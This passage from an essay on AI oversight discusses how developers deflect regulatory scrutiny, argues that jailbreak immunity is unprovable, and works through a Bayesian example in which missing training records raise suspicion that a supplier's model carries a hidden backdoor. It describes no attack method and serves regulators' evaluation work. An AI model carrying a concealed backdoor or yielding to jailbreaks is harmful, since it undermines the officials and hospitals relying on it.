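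Companies can also avoid scrutiny by comparing themselves with competitors. OpenAI answered California's lawsuit partly by saying that every major lab faces the same challenge. Anthropic could similarly cite the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than other opaque models. Such comparisons are a good defense against being singled out, but they don't show that any of the models is safe enough for a hospital.

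A developer can also claim that any restriction a regulator places on it is a pretext. The six questions protect regulators from this accusation if the regulators write down their reasons before they act and apply the same rules to the developer's rivals.

A developer can fairly say that proof is impossible if it then provides whatever assurance it can, because the argument alone gives officials nothing to check. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that immunity to jailbreaks was impossible, but it also built a fix that officials could test.

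Refusing to supply evidence can itself be informative. In the earlier example, 90% of honest suppliers and 30% of dishonest ones could produce complete training records that survived an outside check. Dishonest suppliers are therefore seven times as likely as honest ones to fail to produce them, so a failure raises the probability that a supplier is dishonest from 2% to 12.5%. With harm capped at 500, the expected harm would be 62.5 against a benefit of 10. The regulator could refuse the license on that ground without claiming to know that the model has a backdoor, and could say exactly which records would change the decision.
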